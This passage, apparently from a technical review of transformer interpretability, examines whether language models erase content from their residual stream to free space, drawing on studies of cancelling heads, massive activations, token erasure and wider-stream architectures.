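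Self-repair can't be used to count erasers, however, because some of it has a simpler cause. Removing a head often reduces the norm of the final residual stream, and the last layer normalisation then scales up what remains, including the evidence for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of the effect.

Oskin (2026) trained a model with the same 12-layer design as GPT-2 small and reports in *Through the Looking Glass* that its bottom two layers erase the input token from the directions that the embedding uses. When he inserted a write before the second layer, it kept only about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, compared with up to eight tenths for a write in the last third.

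The tenth looks similar to the 0.12 in GELU-4L, but it describes a write that Oskin added, and later layers could have turned that write toward other directions as well as cancelled it. The model also stores the input token along other directions instead of simply removing it, so this frees no room in the stream as a whole. The stream doesn't seem full either, since Oskin finds that this model uses only about a quarter of its width, and the same quarter at every depth.

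## Erasure in larger models and what it is for

GELU-4L and Oskin's model are small, and neither shows why a model would erase anything. Larger models, many of them from the Llama and Qwen families, also do several things that look like erasure. These behaviors make it easier to compare the possible purposes of erasure, because each would involve erasing different content at a different depth.

### What each purpose predicts

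Erasure could improve a model's predictions in at least four ways. It could free space in the residual stream, as in the 2021 hypothesis. It could remove content that would otherwise distort the scores the unembedding produces. It could correct a wrong prediction from earlier layers. Or it could cancel a by-product, meaning a vector that some layers need but that has no use afterwards. The mostly positional output that six heads erase in GELU-4L may be a by-product of this kind.

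| Purpose | What disappears | When | In a wider stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeing room | anything that later layers no longer need | before later components reuse the direction | less erasure |
| Protecting the output | content along directions the unembedding reads | late | less erasure, if the unembedding ignores some of the extra directions |
| Correcting a guess | a prediction that new evidence contradicts | any time after the guess | no change |
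| Cancelling a by-product | much the same vector on every text | once its use is over | no clear change |

The most telling prediction is that later layers reuse the cleared directions, because only the explanation that erasure frees room requires this. Later layers might write in a cleared direction by chance, so researchers would have to compare cleared directions with ones that no component had cleared.

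### Layers that write against the stream

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. They averaged the results for Llama 3.1 70B over ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. They interpret a cosine of zero as the layer adding something new, a negative cosine as erasing, and a positive one as strengthening what is already there.

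The cosine was close to zero at the first layer and mostly positive at the next few. For the rest of the first half, the layers mostly wrote against the stream. The sign changed abruptly around the middle, and the layers in the second half mostly strengthened existing content. Other Llama 3.1 models and several Qwen 3 models showed a similar pattern.

At face value, this early timing fits freeing room better than protecting the output, since erasure that protects the output should happen late. Layers also depend most on one another in the first half. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half, the layers after it computed nearly the same things as before, though the final predictions changed.

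They infer that all the information must already be in the stream at that point, so its width "might be an important bottleneck". If the stream is fullest in the second half of the model, the bandwidth hypothesis predicts that clearing it would be most useful there, but those layers mostly strengthen what is already there. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that late layers write little that needs new space.

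The cosine is a crude measure of erasure. Csordás and colleagues point out that it can miss new features if a layer writes them while also erasing or strengthening old ones, and that superposition may undermine their interpretation of its sign. The cosine can also mislead when the stream has a large component common to all tokens. Suppose the stream is (10, 1), where the 10 is the same for every token and only the 1 carries information about this one. A layer that writes (−0.5, 0.5) has a cosine of −0.63, which suggests strong erasure, but the stream becomes (9.5, 1.5), so the informative part has grown by half.

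This concern is realistic because the residual streams at neighbouring layers of these models often have a cosine similarity close to 1. Some of that similarity is inevitable in a running sum. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) shows that its measure of effective depth would stay below 2 in a network of any depth, even if every layer added a completely distinct update.

*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) offers a more specific explanation for why layers write against earlier content. It compares what each layer adds with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine between the two is about −0.2, and the effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the network. Writes from layers further apart don't cancel on average. If two consecutive writes have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of the first.

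To find out what the next MLP contributes to this, the researchers removed the previous layer's write from the MLP's input. This showed how much of the MLP's writing against that content depends on the content being present. They made the same comparison using what the previous layer had written at a different token.

The MLP reacted less strongly to the previous layer's actual output than to an output from another token. If it were selectively clearing the previous layer's output, it should have reacted more strongly to the actual one. The MLP seems to shrink most of what it reads, and to shrink the previous layer's actual output somewhat less than other content.

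In gated models, the shrinking comes from neurons whose gates are closed. Swish and GELU dip below zero for negative inputs, so these neurons still write a small amount with its sign reversed. A neuron that reads and writes along the same direction, with vectors of length 1, normally strengthens the content there. But if the gate uses Swish and its input is −1.28, the neuron adds −0.84 to content of 3, leaving 2.16.

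Gerstner and Schütze found that most neurons in the early and middle layers lean toward strengthening what they read. Such neurons would weakly erase it when their gates are closed. In the last layers, most neurons lean the other way, so closed gates would weakly strengthen it. The signs in Llama 3.1 70B change in the same order, but they change at the middle of the network, while the neurons' median turns negative only near the end. This connection is inferred from the signs, but it would explain much of the pattern even if no content had stopped being useful.

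General shrinking of this kind is poor evidence for memory management. *Closed Gates Leak* calls cancellation between layers "weak evidence" about which features a model rejects. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the change from negative to positive cosines to estimate how much of a model's depth is useful, and describes the negative values as feature erasure. The change of sign may still mark a real boundary, but interpreting the negative values as erasure needs separate evidence.

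### Tokens that disappear from the stream

Language models split rare words into several tokens. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, examined what happens to these fragments in that model and in Llama 3 8B.

They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that score each possible token with a weighted sum of the stream's numbers and choose the highest. Some probes had to identify the current token from its own stream, and others one of the three tokens before it or the one after. They trained a separate set for every layer on about 428,000 tokens of varied text.

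The Llama 2 probes were tested on 5,063 prompts about named subjects that the model completed correctly. In the early layers, probes at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars" quickly lost the ability to identify that token and the ones before it. The last tokens of multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles showed the same drop, but the earlier tokens of the names did not.

A probe can fail to recover a token even if no component wrote the token's negative. It also fails if layers move the information to other directions, as Oskin found in his smaller model. The probes might also have learned the wrong directions for the last tokens of names, since most tokens in the training text are of other kinds. Feucht and colleagues report that the effect doesn't seem to come from imbalances in the training data, but they didn't measure whether particular components cancel the token.

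They also used the drop in accuracy to search for groups of tokens that the model treats as units. Of the sequences they found in Wikipedia text with Llama 2 7B, 44.9% were multi-token words or names. With Llama 3 8B, only 5% were, though some of the others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". So the drop holds on average, but it doesn't reliably identify individual words.

Of the findings in larger models, this one best fits the idea that erasure frees room. Earlier studies that Feucht and colleagues cite found that models collect facts about a subject at its last token, also in early layers. The token's identity therefore becomes harder to read at about the same place and depth as new information arrives, and many remaining layers could use the space.

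However, the same pattern would appear if the model were correcting a guess. By itself, "astern" suggests a ship and "Wars" suggests fighting. Those meanings are misleading once the model recognises the whole word or title, so removing them would help however wide the residual stream is.

Famous single-token names, such as "Paris" in many vocabularies, could distinguish the two explanations. The model should collect many facts about Paris, so it should erase the token if it erases tokens to make room, but keep it if it erases tokens because they are misleading. Feucht and colleagues compared the last tokens of names and words with all other tokens, which doesn't isolate this case.

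Leaving a token's embedding in the residual stream can slightly harm the model's predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, researchers deleted the embedding from GPT-2 small's stream just after the first MLP. This lowered the loss (the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token) from 3.047 to 3.044 on 3,000 documents. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score them, so a leftover embedding makes the model more likely to repeat the current token. The improvement may therefore come from removing this bias rather than from freeing room in the stream.

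### Huge values that appear early and vanish late

The clearest cancellation in large models involves a few very large numbers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that numbers in Llama 2 7B's stream have a median size of about 0.2, but a handful exceed 1,000. These massive activations occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

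When the researchers set four of them to zero in layer 2, the model's perplexity became infinite and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the same four to their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on these values being present, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

Massive activations seem to be used mainly in attention. Many heads attend heavily to the tokens that have them, which researchers call attention sinks, and receive nearly the same vector from these tokens every time. Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 that gives each head a learned key and value to attend to instead. It developed no massive activations and performed as well as the standard model.

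Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the values disappear when one or a few blocks near the end write numbers of about the same size and the opposite sign in the same dimensions. The table counts each layer as two blocks, an odd-numbered attention block and an even-numbered MLP block.

| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that write the massive activations | Blocks that cancel them |
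|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In Llama 3 8B, the cancelling block is number 64, the last in the model.

The cancelling blocks can be fairly accurate despite layer normalisation, because the size of the values hardly varies from text to text. In Llama 2 7B the largest value averages 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0, so a block that always subtracted the average would typically be off by about 5%.

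The MLPs that write and cancel the values also have unusual weights. In the affected dimensions, each MLP's output grows roughly with the square of how far its input points along one direction. Few tokens have streams that point that way, so the MLP writes huge numbers for those tokens and ordinary ones for the rest. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single number in the writing MLP's input controls whether the massive activations appear.

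A short calculation shows why the model has to remove them. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the two largest values are about 2,557 and −1,507. Before the unembedding reads the stream, RMSNorm therefore divides every number by at least

√((2557² + 1507²)/4096) ≈ 46

A typical value of 0.2 would shrink to about 0.004, and the scores would hardly depend on the rest of the stream. After the first full stop, the model would make much the same prediction in every text.

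The massive activations are therefore a by-product that would ruin the output if they remained. Their late removal fits both explanations, but not the idea that removing them frees room for other information. They take up only two of 4,096 dimensions, and in Llama 3 8B the last block removes them, so no later layer could write to the cleared space.

Some models' massive activations are less predictable from position in the text than Llama's. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaced the content along the direction in which each model's stream varies most with an average. In Llama-3.1-8B, using one average over all positions raised the loss from 2.600 to 4.610, but using a separate average for each position left it at 2.600. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using separate averages still raised the loss from 2.578 to 4.437.

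So position is enough to predict this content in Llama but not in Qwen. Its size could still be constant in Qwen, because a value that appears at every punctuation mark could always have the same size without having a fixed position.

The link to attention sinks also varies between models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first layer's MLP output at the first token eliminated the sinks in Llama 3 8B. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect from fixing three dimensions at zero or at their median, which reduced attention to the first token from 0.675 to 0.049. But the paper, which examined GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, concludes that the causal connection depends on the architecture.

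Models can be trained without massive activations with little or no increase in perplexity. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compares models with about 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The standard design reached a perplexity of 10.1, and its largest value was 3,818. A version with an extra normalisation step after each block reached 9.8, with a largest value of 520. A version in which each head could scale its own output according to the current stream reached 10.1, with a largest value of 186.

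*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar effect of gated attention in Pythia-410M, where the largest observed value fell from 17,536 to 378. A model that never writes such large values does not need to cancel them at the end. Models therefore need this erasure because of a particular way of controlling attention, which other designs replace.

### Heads that cancel predictions

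The suppressing head in GPT-2 small is the best example of erasure that corrects an earlier prediction. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love", and lowers the word's score, which makes the correct answer, "war", more likely.

The head detects what to cancel through its query, which determines where it attends and contains the model's current prediction. The vector it writes comes from the earlier word. The more strongly the model predicts "love", the more the head attends to the earlier "love" and the more it subtracts. A search for heads that attend to their own position would miss this head, even though the amount it removes depends on what the residual stream contains.

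The researchers checked how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for by discarding everything else it does. For each of the 5% of earlier words that the model predicted most strongly at that point, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that word's own score. The reduced head retained 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

We would expect this dependence on the current prediction if the head is correcting a guess, but not if its effect is a by-product. The head makes the prediction worse on many individual words. It seems to hedge against overconfident copying, which helps on average but sometimes lowers the score of the correct next word.

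*Copy Suppression* considers three reasons why training might produce such heads, none of which involves room in the residual stream. The heads could make the model less overconfident, stop it from copying words too readily, or counteract its tendency to repeat the current token, which comes from using the same vectors for embedding and scoring. The last reason can't be the whole explanation, because weaker versions of these heads also occur in Pythia models, which use separate vectors.

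*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) shows that a head can lower the right answer's score without erasing anything. The paper studies heads that help models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Some of them, called "writers", raise the correct label's score, while "cancellers" lower it. Removing the cancellers improved the measure for the correct label by 0.13 to 0.29 nats (the unit of the loss) in every main setting.

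In one setting, removing the writers changed the measure by −0.25, removing the cancellers changed it by +0.29, and removing both changed it by almost nothing. If the cancellers read and reversed what the writers wrote, they would have nothing to cancel once the writers were gone, so removing both groups would have the same effect as removing the writers alone.

The two effects add up, as they did to within 0.09 nats in the other settings. The cancellers apparently push against the correct answer whether or not the writers have pushed for it. They resemble the component in the two-dimensional example that always writes (−3, 0), which lowers a value without first reading it.

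### One act of erasure with two purposes

A defender of the bandwidth hypothesis can reply that erasure may serve two purposes at once. Training strengthens whatever reduces the loss, so one component can have several functions. When a head removes a wrong guess, it improves the output and also leaves less interference for later layers. If the better output lowers the loss by 0.05 nats and the reduced interference lowers it by another 0.01, training reinforces the head for the full 0.06. Finding the first benefit therefore doesn't rule out the second.

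The purposes of erasure also overlap. For example, GELU-4L might have to remove the by-product only because its residual stream has no direction that the unembedding ignores, which is a shortage of space.

This argument doesn't apply to massive activations, because normalisation makes them harmful in any direction. With 100 times as many dimensions, the same two values would still give a root mean square of at least 4.6, so normalisation would shrink a value of 0.2 to about 0.04. The argument also doesn't apply to wrong guesses, which are worth correcting however much room the residual stream has.

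The room freed by any one erasure is also likely to be a small benefit. In the earlier example with 512 dimensions, removing one of 50 active features reduces the interference from 0.309 to 0.306, about 1%. This reduction applies to every later component that reads the stream, so the total benefit could still be worthwhile, especially if one component clears many features at once. But when a component corrects the output, the main benefit is immediate.

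Extra room helps only through later components, so researchers can separate the two benefits by measuring how much of a head's effect passes through those components. *Copy Suppression* already contains most of this test. It split the head's effect on the loss by route and found that most of it went directly to the output. Up to half of the remainder went through another head that suppresses copying. Extra room can therefore explain only a small part of this head's benefit. However, only one full layer follows the head, so a large benefit from extra room would be unlikely to appear here.

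The reply is much stronger for erasure in early layers, such as the disappearing tokens in Llama and the token-suppressing neurons in OPT, because dozens of later layers could benefit. Some models also carry content that makes their predictions worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that removing the direction with the second-largest variation in Gemma-2-9B lowered the loss from 2.759 to 2.665, while removing random directions made no difference. The removed direction may have interfered with other content or directly distorted the output, and the change in loss alone can't distinguish these explanations.

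If erasure can serve two purposes, the bandwidth hypothesis is harder to refute, but finding erasure no longer supports it. The predictions about width and reuse still apply, because even a secondary benefit should be larger in a narrow residual stream.

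## Training experiments that change the stream

If transformers erase old content to free up space, they should erase less when they have a wider residual stream. Testing this requires models that are nearly identical except for the width of their streams. Such models are difficult to make with a standard transformer but possible with several newer designs, although most of the researchers who built those designs were trying to improve models rather than study erasure.

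### Why a wider stream costs more

Every component of a standard transformer reads from and writes to the whole stream. In a model with 768 stream dimensions, an ordinary neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. Doubling the stream to 1,536 dimensions doubles the number of weights in every neuron and attention head.

Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, calculate that doubling the width of GPT-2 medium's stream while leaving everything else the same doubles the number of parameters and adds about 94% to the computation. Designers usually add neurons as they widen the stream, and parameters and computation then grow with the square of the width, as *Virtual Width Networks* (2025) points out.

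A wider transformer usually predicts text better, but the extra parameters would help even if the residual stream had plenty of room. The newer designs therefore separate the residual width, the size of the state carried between layers, from the compute width, the size of the vector each layer processes. Each layer reads a compressed version of the large state, computes at the usual width, and writes the result back into the state.

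### A stream in the form of a matrix

Mak and Flanigan replace each token's stream vector with a matrix. Components write short data vectors into the matrix, each under a key, which is a learned vector that works somewhat like an address. To store the data vector *x* under the key *w*, a component multiplies every number in *w* by every number in *x*. This gives a matrix called the outer product, *w* ⊗ *x*, which the component adds to the stream:

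*M*′ = *M* + *w* ⊗ *x*

To read, a component uses a key *r* to take a weighted sum of the matrix's rows. If the stream holds several data vectors, the component gets back

*r* · *M* = (*r* · *w*₁) *x*₁ + (*r* · *w*₂) *x*₂ + …

Suppose one component stores (3, 1) under the key (1, 0), and another stores (2, 5) under (0, 1). The rows of the matrix are then (3, 1) and (2, 5), and reading with (1, 0) returns exactly (3, 1). If the second key were (0.6, 0.8), the rows would be (4.2, 4) and (1.6, 4). Reading with (1, 0) would then return (4.2, 4), which is the first data vector plus 0.6 times the second. This is the same kind of interference as in an ordinary stream. Longer keys reduce it because they can differ in more directions.

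The size of the stream equals the length of a key times the length of a data vector. The data vectors have 64 numbers, the size GPT-2's heads already use, so 12-number keys give a stream of 768 and 64-number keys give a stream of 4,096. With either key length, each head still processes 64 numbers, and the MLP reads 12 data vectors, joins them into a vector of 768, and writes its output back in 12 pieces. Enlarging the stream lengthens only the keys, which are a tiny part of the model.

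Mak and Flanigan trained six models the size of GPT-2 small, with stream widths of 384, 768, 1,536, 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096. The largest and smallest models differed by less than 1% in parameters and computation. The loss on held-out text fell with each increase in width. The model with a width of 4,096 reached the final loss of the 768 model with 25% fewer tokens and 23% less computation.

When the stream was the same size as GPT-2's, the matrix design reached about the same final training loss (3.42 compared with 3.43) with fewer parameters. The matrix form alone hardly lowers the loss, so the further improvement probably comes from the longer keys. Of the experiments on language models, this one gives the cleanest evidence that stream width limits performance, at least in small models.

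Mak and Flanigan also compared their matrix design with others that try to manage the stream's contents. One uses gates to control how much of each layer's output is carried forward, and another uses an LSTM, an older kind of network that can learn to discard stored information. The matrix design reached a lower loss with fewer parameters and less computation. This might suggest that enlarging the stream helps more than managing its contents better, but the designs differ in many other ways, and Mak and Flanigan used standard transformer settings for all of them instead of tuning each one.

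### Carrying noise through an image model

Width has a much larger effect in image generation. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, the network takes a noisy image and can predict either the clean image or the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise. A simple formula converts either prediction into the other, but a network that predicts the clean image can discard the noise from its residual stream early, while one that predicts the velocity has to carry the noise to its last layer.

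Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how much these demands differ. Their network divides images into 16 × 16-pixel patches of 768 numbers each. Eight directions account for 90% of the variation in clean patches, but it takes 668 to account for the same share of the variation in the velocity.

They then gave the network four parallel residual streams instead of one, with almost no change in parameters or computation. The table gives the FID, which measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. In the last two rows, the network works with features from a pretrained image model instead of pixels.

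| Network predicts | FID with one stream | FID with four streams |
|---|---|---|
| clean image, pixels | 10.19 | 9.78 |
| velocity, pixels | 139.83 | 25.36 |
| clean features | 5.50 | 3.93 |
| velocity of features | 16.56 | 3.98 |

The extra streams help most where the network has to carry the most information. If they just made any network easier to train, we would expect a bigger gain in the first row.

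A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Liang and colleagues added a direct connection from the noisy input to the output, controlled by a single learned number, so the stream no longer had to carry the noise. The velocity model then reached an FID of 9.99, much better than with four streams.

They contrast their result with an earlier one for a diffusion model that works on compressed images, where extra streams improved the FID only from 2.36 to 2.18. The two models differ too much for a direct comparison, but we would expect a modest gain if the earlier model had less noise to carry or was already close to its limit.

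This is good evidence that a residual stream can run short of room. But the velocity model needs the noise until the end, so erasing it would make the output worse. A shortage of room could still make erasing other content more useful, but the experiment didn't measure whether it does.

The clean-image model also shows that a model can keep unwanted content out of the stream instead of erasing it. Liang and colleagues measured how strongly each model's embedding passes on the different directions in a patch. For the clean-image model, the 64 directions in which clean patches vary most received 61.5% of the total, and the 64 in which they vary least received 0.04%. For the velocity model, the shares were 10.0% and 7.0%. The clean-image model therefore has little noise to erase later in the directions of least variation.

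### Several streams in a language model

The four-stream design comes from *Hyper-Connections* (2024), by researchers at ByteDance. The model keeps several parallel streams for each token. Each layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, processes a vector of the usual width, and adds its output to every stream with a separate weight. At each layer, a matrix also mixes the streams with one another.

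This mixing could erase content without any head or neuron being involved. If every matrix entry that multiplies the second stream is zero, everything in that stream disappears at once.

However, unrestricted mixing makes large models unstable. If each of 100 successive layers multiplied the streams by 1.1, they would end up almost 14,000 times as large. *mHC* (2025) prevents this by requiring the mixing matrix to have non-negative entries, with each row and each column adding up to 1. Each stream then becomes a weighted average of all the streams, and mixing leaves their total unchanged. For example, if two streams hold 3 and 1 along some direction, mixing them equally gives 2 and 2, which keeps the total of 4 but loses the difference between the streams.

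According to *GHC* (2026), a simpler version that carries every stream forward unchanged performs about as well, and several recent language models use it. So the benefit of extra streams doesn't depend on being able to clear them by mixing, though heads and neurons in these models can still erase in the ordinary way.

*Hierarchical Residuals* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these designs using the same 12-layer model, with a compute width of 768 and 50 billion tokens of training. They include virtual width, which divides the streams into finer pieces, and the paper's own design, a wide state that the model updates only four times.

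| Design | Residual width ÷ compute width | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1 | 3.1941 |
| Hyper-Connections | 2 | 3.1649 |
| Hyper-Connections | 4 | 3.1533 |
| mHC | 2 | 3.1871 |
| mHC | 4 | 3.1459 |
| Virtual width | 2 | 3.1400 |
| Virtual width | 4 | 3.1228 |
| Hierarchical Residuals | 2 | 3.1300 |

Every wider design has a lower loss than the standard transformer, and each design tested at two widths has a lower loss at the larger one. The differences are small, though, and benchmark accuracy doesn't closely follow loss. Virtual width at four times the compute width has the lowest loss, but its average accuracy is 45.86%, compared with 46.91% for the standard model.

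The improvement carries over to a larger model. Wang and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Doubling the residual width with their design lowered its validation loss by 0.018 and raised its average accuracy by 1.14 points.

The studies disagree about where the gains level off. Wang and colleagues found little benefit beyond twice the compute width. *Virtual Width Networks* reports that each doubling lowers the loss by roughly the same amount, and that a model with eight times the width learned next-token prediction more than twice as fast. *xHC* (2026) finds that mHC gains little from more than four streams.

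*xHC* attributes this partly to each layer still producing one output of the usual width, which doesn't provide enough new information for a growing number of streams. Its design gives the layers richer content to write and updates only four of 16 streams at a time. In an 18-billion-parameter model, this raised the average benchmark score by 4.0 points over mHC. If mHC's extra streams go underused because the layers write too little, its problem with that many streams is nearly the opposite of crowding.

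### How much of the gain comes from room

A wider stream might help because it holds more, but these designs also change how easily a model trains. Wang and colleagues separated some of the causes. Their design groups the layers into four blocks. The layers within a block add to an ordinary 768-dimensional stream, and the model carries a 1,536-dimensional state between blocks. Each block reads from this state through one learned matrix and writes back through another. The model then normalises the whole state so that it doesn't grow with depth.

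They trained versions with only some of these parts:

| Version | Validation loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 3.1941 | |
| Extra normalisation only | 3.1714 | 0.0227 |
| Separate state between blocks, same width | 3.1573 | 0.0141 |
| Separate state, double width | 3.1300 | 0.0273 |

The last step accounts for about 43% of the total improvement, so more than half comes from changes that add no width. The last step also adds parameters, because a wider state needs larger read and write matrices, so its gain can't be attributed entirely to the extra room in the state.

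But extra parameters are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues made the state between blocks narrower than the layers, at 576 dimensions, the model did no better than with the extra normalisation alone, even though it had more parameters. Doubling the state's width also helped much less when the read and write matrices were random and fixed, with a loss of 3.1614, so extra width helps mainly when the model can learn what to store in it.

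If the counting argument is right, width should matter more in deeper models, since more layers write to the same stream. Wang and colleagues trained models with 8 to 128 layers and a compute width of 512 to test how depth affects the design. Going from 64 to 128 layers improved the standard model less than its earlier trend predicted, while a double-width model with eight blocks stayed close to its trend. Crowding could explain this result, but so could burying, because the extra normalisation keeps later writes from becoming small compared with the stream.

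A wider stream seems to give more than a head start. *Virtual Width Networks* reports that the difference in loss grew as training continued, whereas a model that only learned faster at first should lose its lead. However, the wider model could have been easier to optimise throughout training, so the growing difference doesn't prove that the gain came from extra room. The most reasonable reading is that room is somewhat scarce in standard language models. A reduction of 0.0273 in the loss lowers perplexity by about 2.7%, which is useful but much smaller than the gain that rescued the velocity model.

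### Giving each layer an eraser

Deep Delta Learning, the design with the gate β, comes closer to testing erasure itself. Each layer chooses a direction *k* of length 1, reads how much of it the stream holds, and moves that amount toward a target *v*:

*h*′ = *h* + β(*v* − *k* · *h*)*k*

If the stream is (3, 1), *k* is (1, 0), the target is 2 and β is 1, the layer removes the 3 and writes the 2, leaving (2, 1). Zhang and colleagues also trained a write-only version that leaves out the term −*k* · *h*. It would add the 2 to the old 3 and leave (5, 1).

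They compared the two versions at the normal residual width and with a state four times as large. The models had about 124 million parameters and trained on 49 billion tokens.

| State size | Loss with erasure | Loss with writing only | Benefit of erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 2.8482 | 2.8608 | 0.0126 |
| four times normal | 2.8329 | 2.8406 | 0.0077 |

Erasure helps about 39% less in the larger state, as the bandwidth hypothesis predicts. But each loss comes from a single training run, so we don't know how much the benefit would vary between runs. The larger models also have extra parts that combine the four channels of the state and mix in information from neighbouring tokens.

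The state now stores four numbers along each direction instead of one, but this doesn't give the layers more directions to write in. A layer still selects a direction in 768 dimensions, and when it edits that direction, it edits all four numbers, each with its own target.

The write-only model is also a weak control. At the normal width it does worse than a standard transformer, which had a loss of 2.8543. The design ignores the length of a layer's output and writes a new target instead, so without the subtraction, each new target is added to whatever was there before. Part of the 0.0126 may therefore come from breaking this particular design.

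The complete design at normal width lowered the loss by only 0.0061 compared with the standard transformer, and by 0.0014 in a larger model with 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The larger model has 1.5 times as many layers per dimension, so crowding should have made an eraser more valuable, if anything. This result is evidence against the hypothesis and the other comparison is evidence for it, but both are weak because each model was trained only once.

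*Depth Memory* tests something similar in a separate memory alongside the ordinary stream. Layers store their outputs there under keys. Before storing an output, the model checks what the memory already returns for that key and writes a correction based on the difference between the two. In models with 400 million parameters, the complete design lowered perplexity by 0.78 compared with a standard transformer. Replacing the corrections with plain addition reduced this improvement by only 0.07, and switching off a learned forgetting factor improved perplexity by 0.01.

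Being able to correct old content provides less than a tenth of the benefit. This is surprising if clutter hurts performance, because the memory is small. Its keys have eight numbers, while it stores the outputs of at least 16 attention and MLP layers, so the keys have to overlap. However, the model keeps its ordinary stream, where heads and neurons can still erase content, so the result doesn't show that erasure is useless there.

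### Letting layers choose what to read

Another approach makes erasure largely unnecessary. In Attention Residuals, a design from the team behind the Kimi language models, the model stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to a running sum. Each later layer then reads a weighted mixture of the stored outputs. If *v*₀ is the token's embedding and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the layer outputs, the input to a layer is

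α₀*v*₀ + α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + …

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer sets them by comparing a learned query vector with a normalized copy of each stored output.

If the stored vectors are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), a standard stream holds their sum, (5, 3), and every later layer has to work with that. With Attention Residuals, one layer can use the weights 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 and read (0.25, 1), which is mostly the second vector. The next layer can still give most of its weight to (3, 0), whereas in a standard stream, a component that erases (3, 0) removes it for every later layer.

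The Kimi team was motivated by dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Dilution is their word for earlier outputs getting buried as the stream grows, which is a different problem from a shortage of dimensions.

*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that storing every output takes a lot of memory. A lower-memory version groups successive layers into blocks and stores only the sum of each block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large mixture-of-experts model that uses this version with four transformer layers per block. Outputs within a block still share a sum, so a component could usefully erase something from it.

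In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the full version reached a validation loss of 3.1566 and the block version 3.1649, both better than the standard model's 3.1941. *Depth Memory* found that the block version did better, with a perplexity of 12.12, compared with 12.35 for the full version and 12.73 for a standard transformer. If the main problem with a running sum were that outputs crowd one another, keeping them all separate should have worked best in both studies.

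The gains may come instead from letting layers reread specific earlier outputs. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) keeps the running sum and also lets layers choose among the changes earlier layers made to it. At 7.6 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity by 8.2%. Old content stays in the sum, so the improvement can't come from leaving it out.

### Counting erasers at different widths

These experiments measure how well models perform, but not how many components erase information in streams of different widths. A gain from width is compatible with a standard transformer that erases a lot to save room, and also with one that never erases and works despite the interference.

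The matrix design would be convenient for the missing experiment, because its width can change at almost no cost and its heads are easy to inspect. A head reads with one key, *r*, and writes with another, *w*. If it attends to its own position with weight *a* and normalisation divides the stream by *s*, the fraction of the content under *w* that remains is

1 + *a*(*r* · *w*)/*s*

This is the same formula as for an ordinary head, except that *r* · *w* replaces the eigenvalue. A strongly negative cosine between the two keys would therefore be a first sign of erasure.

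A simple count of negative cosines would be misleading, however, because it could fall sharply as the stream widens even if training had nothing to do with it. In the 384 stream, the keys have six numbers, and about one random pair in eight has a cosine below −0.5. In the 4,096 stream, the keys have 64 numbers, and fewer than one random pair in 10,000 has a cosine that low. Researchers would have to compare each model with random keys, and then hide each write from its suspected erasers, as Janiak and colleagues did in GELU-4L.

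They would also need several training runs at each width. Since the wider models learn faster, it would make sense to compare the models at the same loss as well as after the same number of tokens.

A fall in erasure in a wider stream wouldn't by itself show that a model erases to free space, because a model that erases to protect its output might also erase less. The matrix design offers a way to separate these purposes. In a model of GPT-2 small's size, the unembedding reads the stream with 12 keys. If each key has 64 numbers, at least 52 independent key directions have no direct effect on the scores, apart from a small effect through normalisation. A component that clears content along those directions can't be directly correcting the output.

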